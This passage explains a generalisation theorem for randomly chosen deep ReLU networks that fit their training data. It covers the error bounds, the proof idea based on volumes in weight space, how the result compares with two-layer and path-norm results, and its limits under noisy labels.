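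Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a version of this for deep ReLU networks. They consider all networks of width m and depth L whose weights lie between −M and M and whose outputs match every training label to within a small tolerance. They then pick one of these networks uniformly at random, with no preference for simple functions. The theorem assumes that a smaller network, of width m₀ and depth L₀, could produce the labels. The probability that the random network's prediction on a new input is outside the tolerance is then at most of order

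m₀ L₀ m L / n,

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the numbers of inputs and outputs.

The proof compares volumes in weight space. A network that is wrong on a fraction t of inputs fits all n examples with probability at most e^(−tn), so few bad networks fit a large sample. The good networks include every large network that contains the small one. Part of such a network has approximately the small network's weights, and strongly negative biases switch off the other neurons. Those neurons output zero, so their outgoing weights can take any value. If the good networks fill a fraction e^(−K) of weight space, a network chosen at random from those that fit the examples is unlikely to have an error much above K/n.

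Ignoring logarithms and the factor L₀, K is roughly the number of weights we have to fix. For a small network of width 10 inside one of width 1,000 and depth 10, we have to fix about 100,000 of roughly 10 million weights. The required sample size therefore depends on a small fraction of the weights.

For the two-layer networks that most of the theory concerns, the theorem's bound is no better than one obtained by counting every weight. The neurons to be switched off receive the inputs directly, so the proof has to fix all their hidden weights as well. The bound also grows in proportion to the width m, so it cannot explain why test error fell as networks widened in the 2014 experiment.

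For deep, narrow networks, random selection can match the rate of a path-norm penalty. Suppose the target has Barron norm γ and d inputs, the labels have no noise, and the depth grows suitably with the sample. Madhow and Wang bound the squared error of a random perfect fit, after limiting its output to the target's range, by a quantity of order

γ² (m/n)^((d+3)/(2d+3)),

up to logarithmic factors, provided the width m is above 2d + 3. The exponent of n is the one that Parhi and Nowak proved for penalised two-layer networks. The target still needs a small Barron norm, but nothing keeps the path norm of the selected network small.

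The result is weaker when labels are noisy. If a fraction ε of the labels are wrong and the network must fit them all, the guaranteed error is of order mε, again up to logarithmic factors. For a width m of 100, the guarantee no longer limits the error once about 1 per cent of the labels are wrong. Nobody can carry out the random selection for networks of realistic size, so the result is a theorem about typical perfect fits rather than a training method. It shows that good predictions do not always require an optimiser that favours networks that generalise, but it does not show that the networks gradient descent finds are typical of all those that fit the data.
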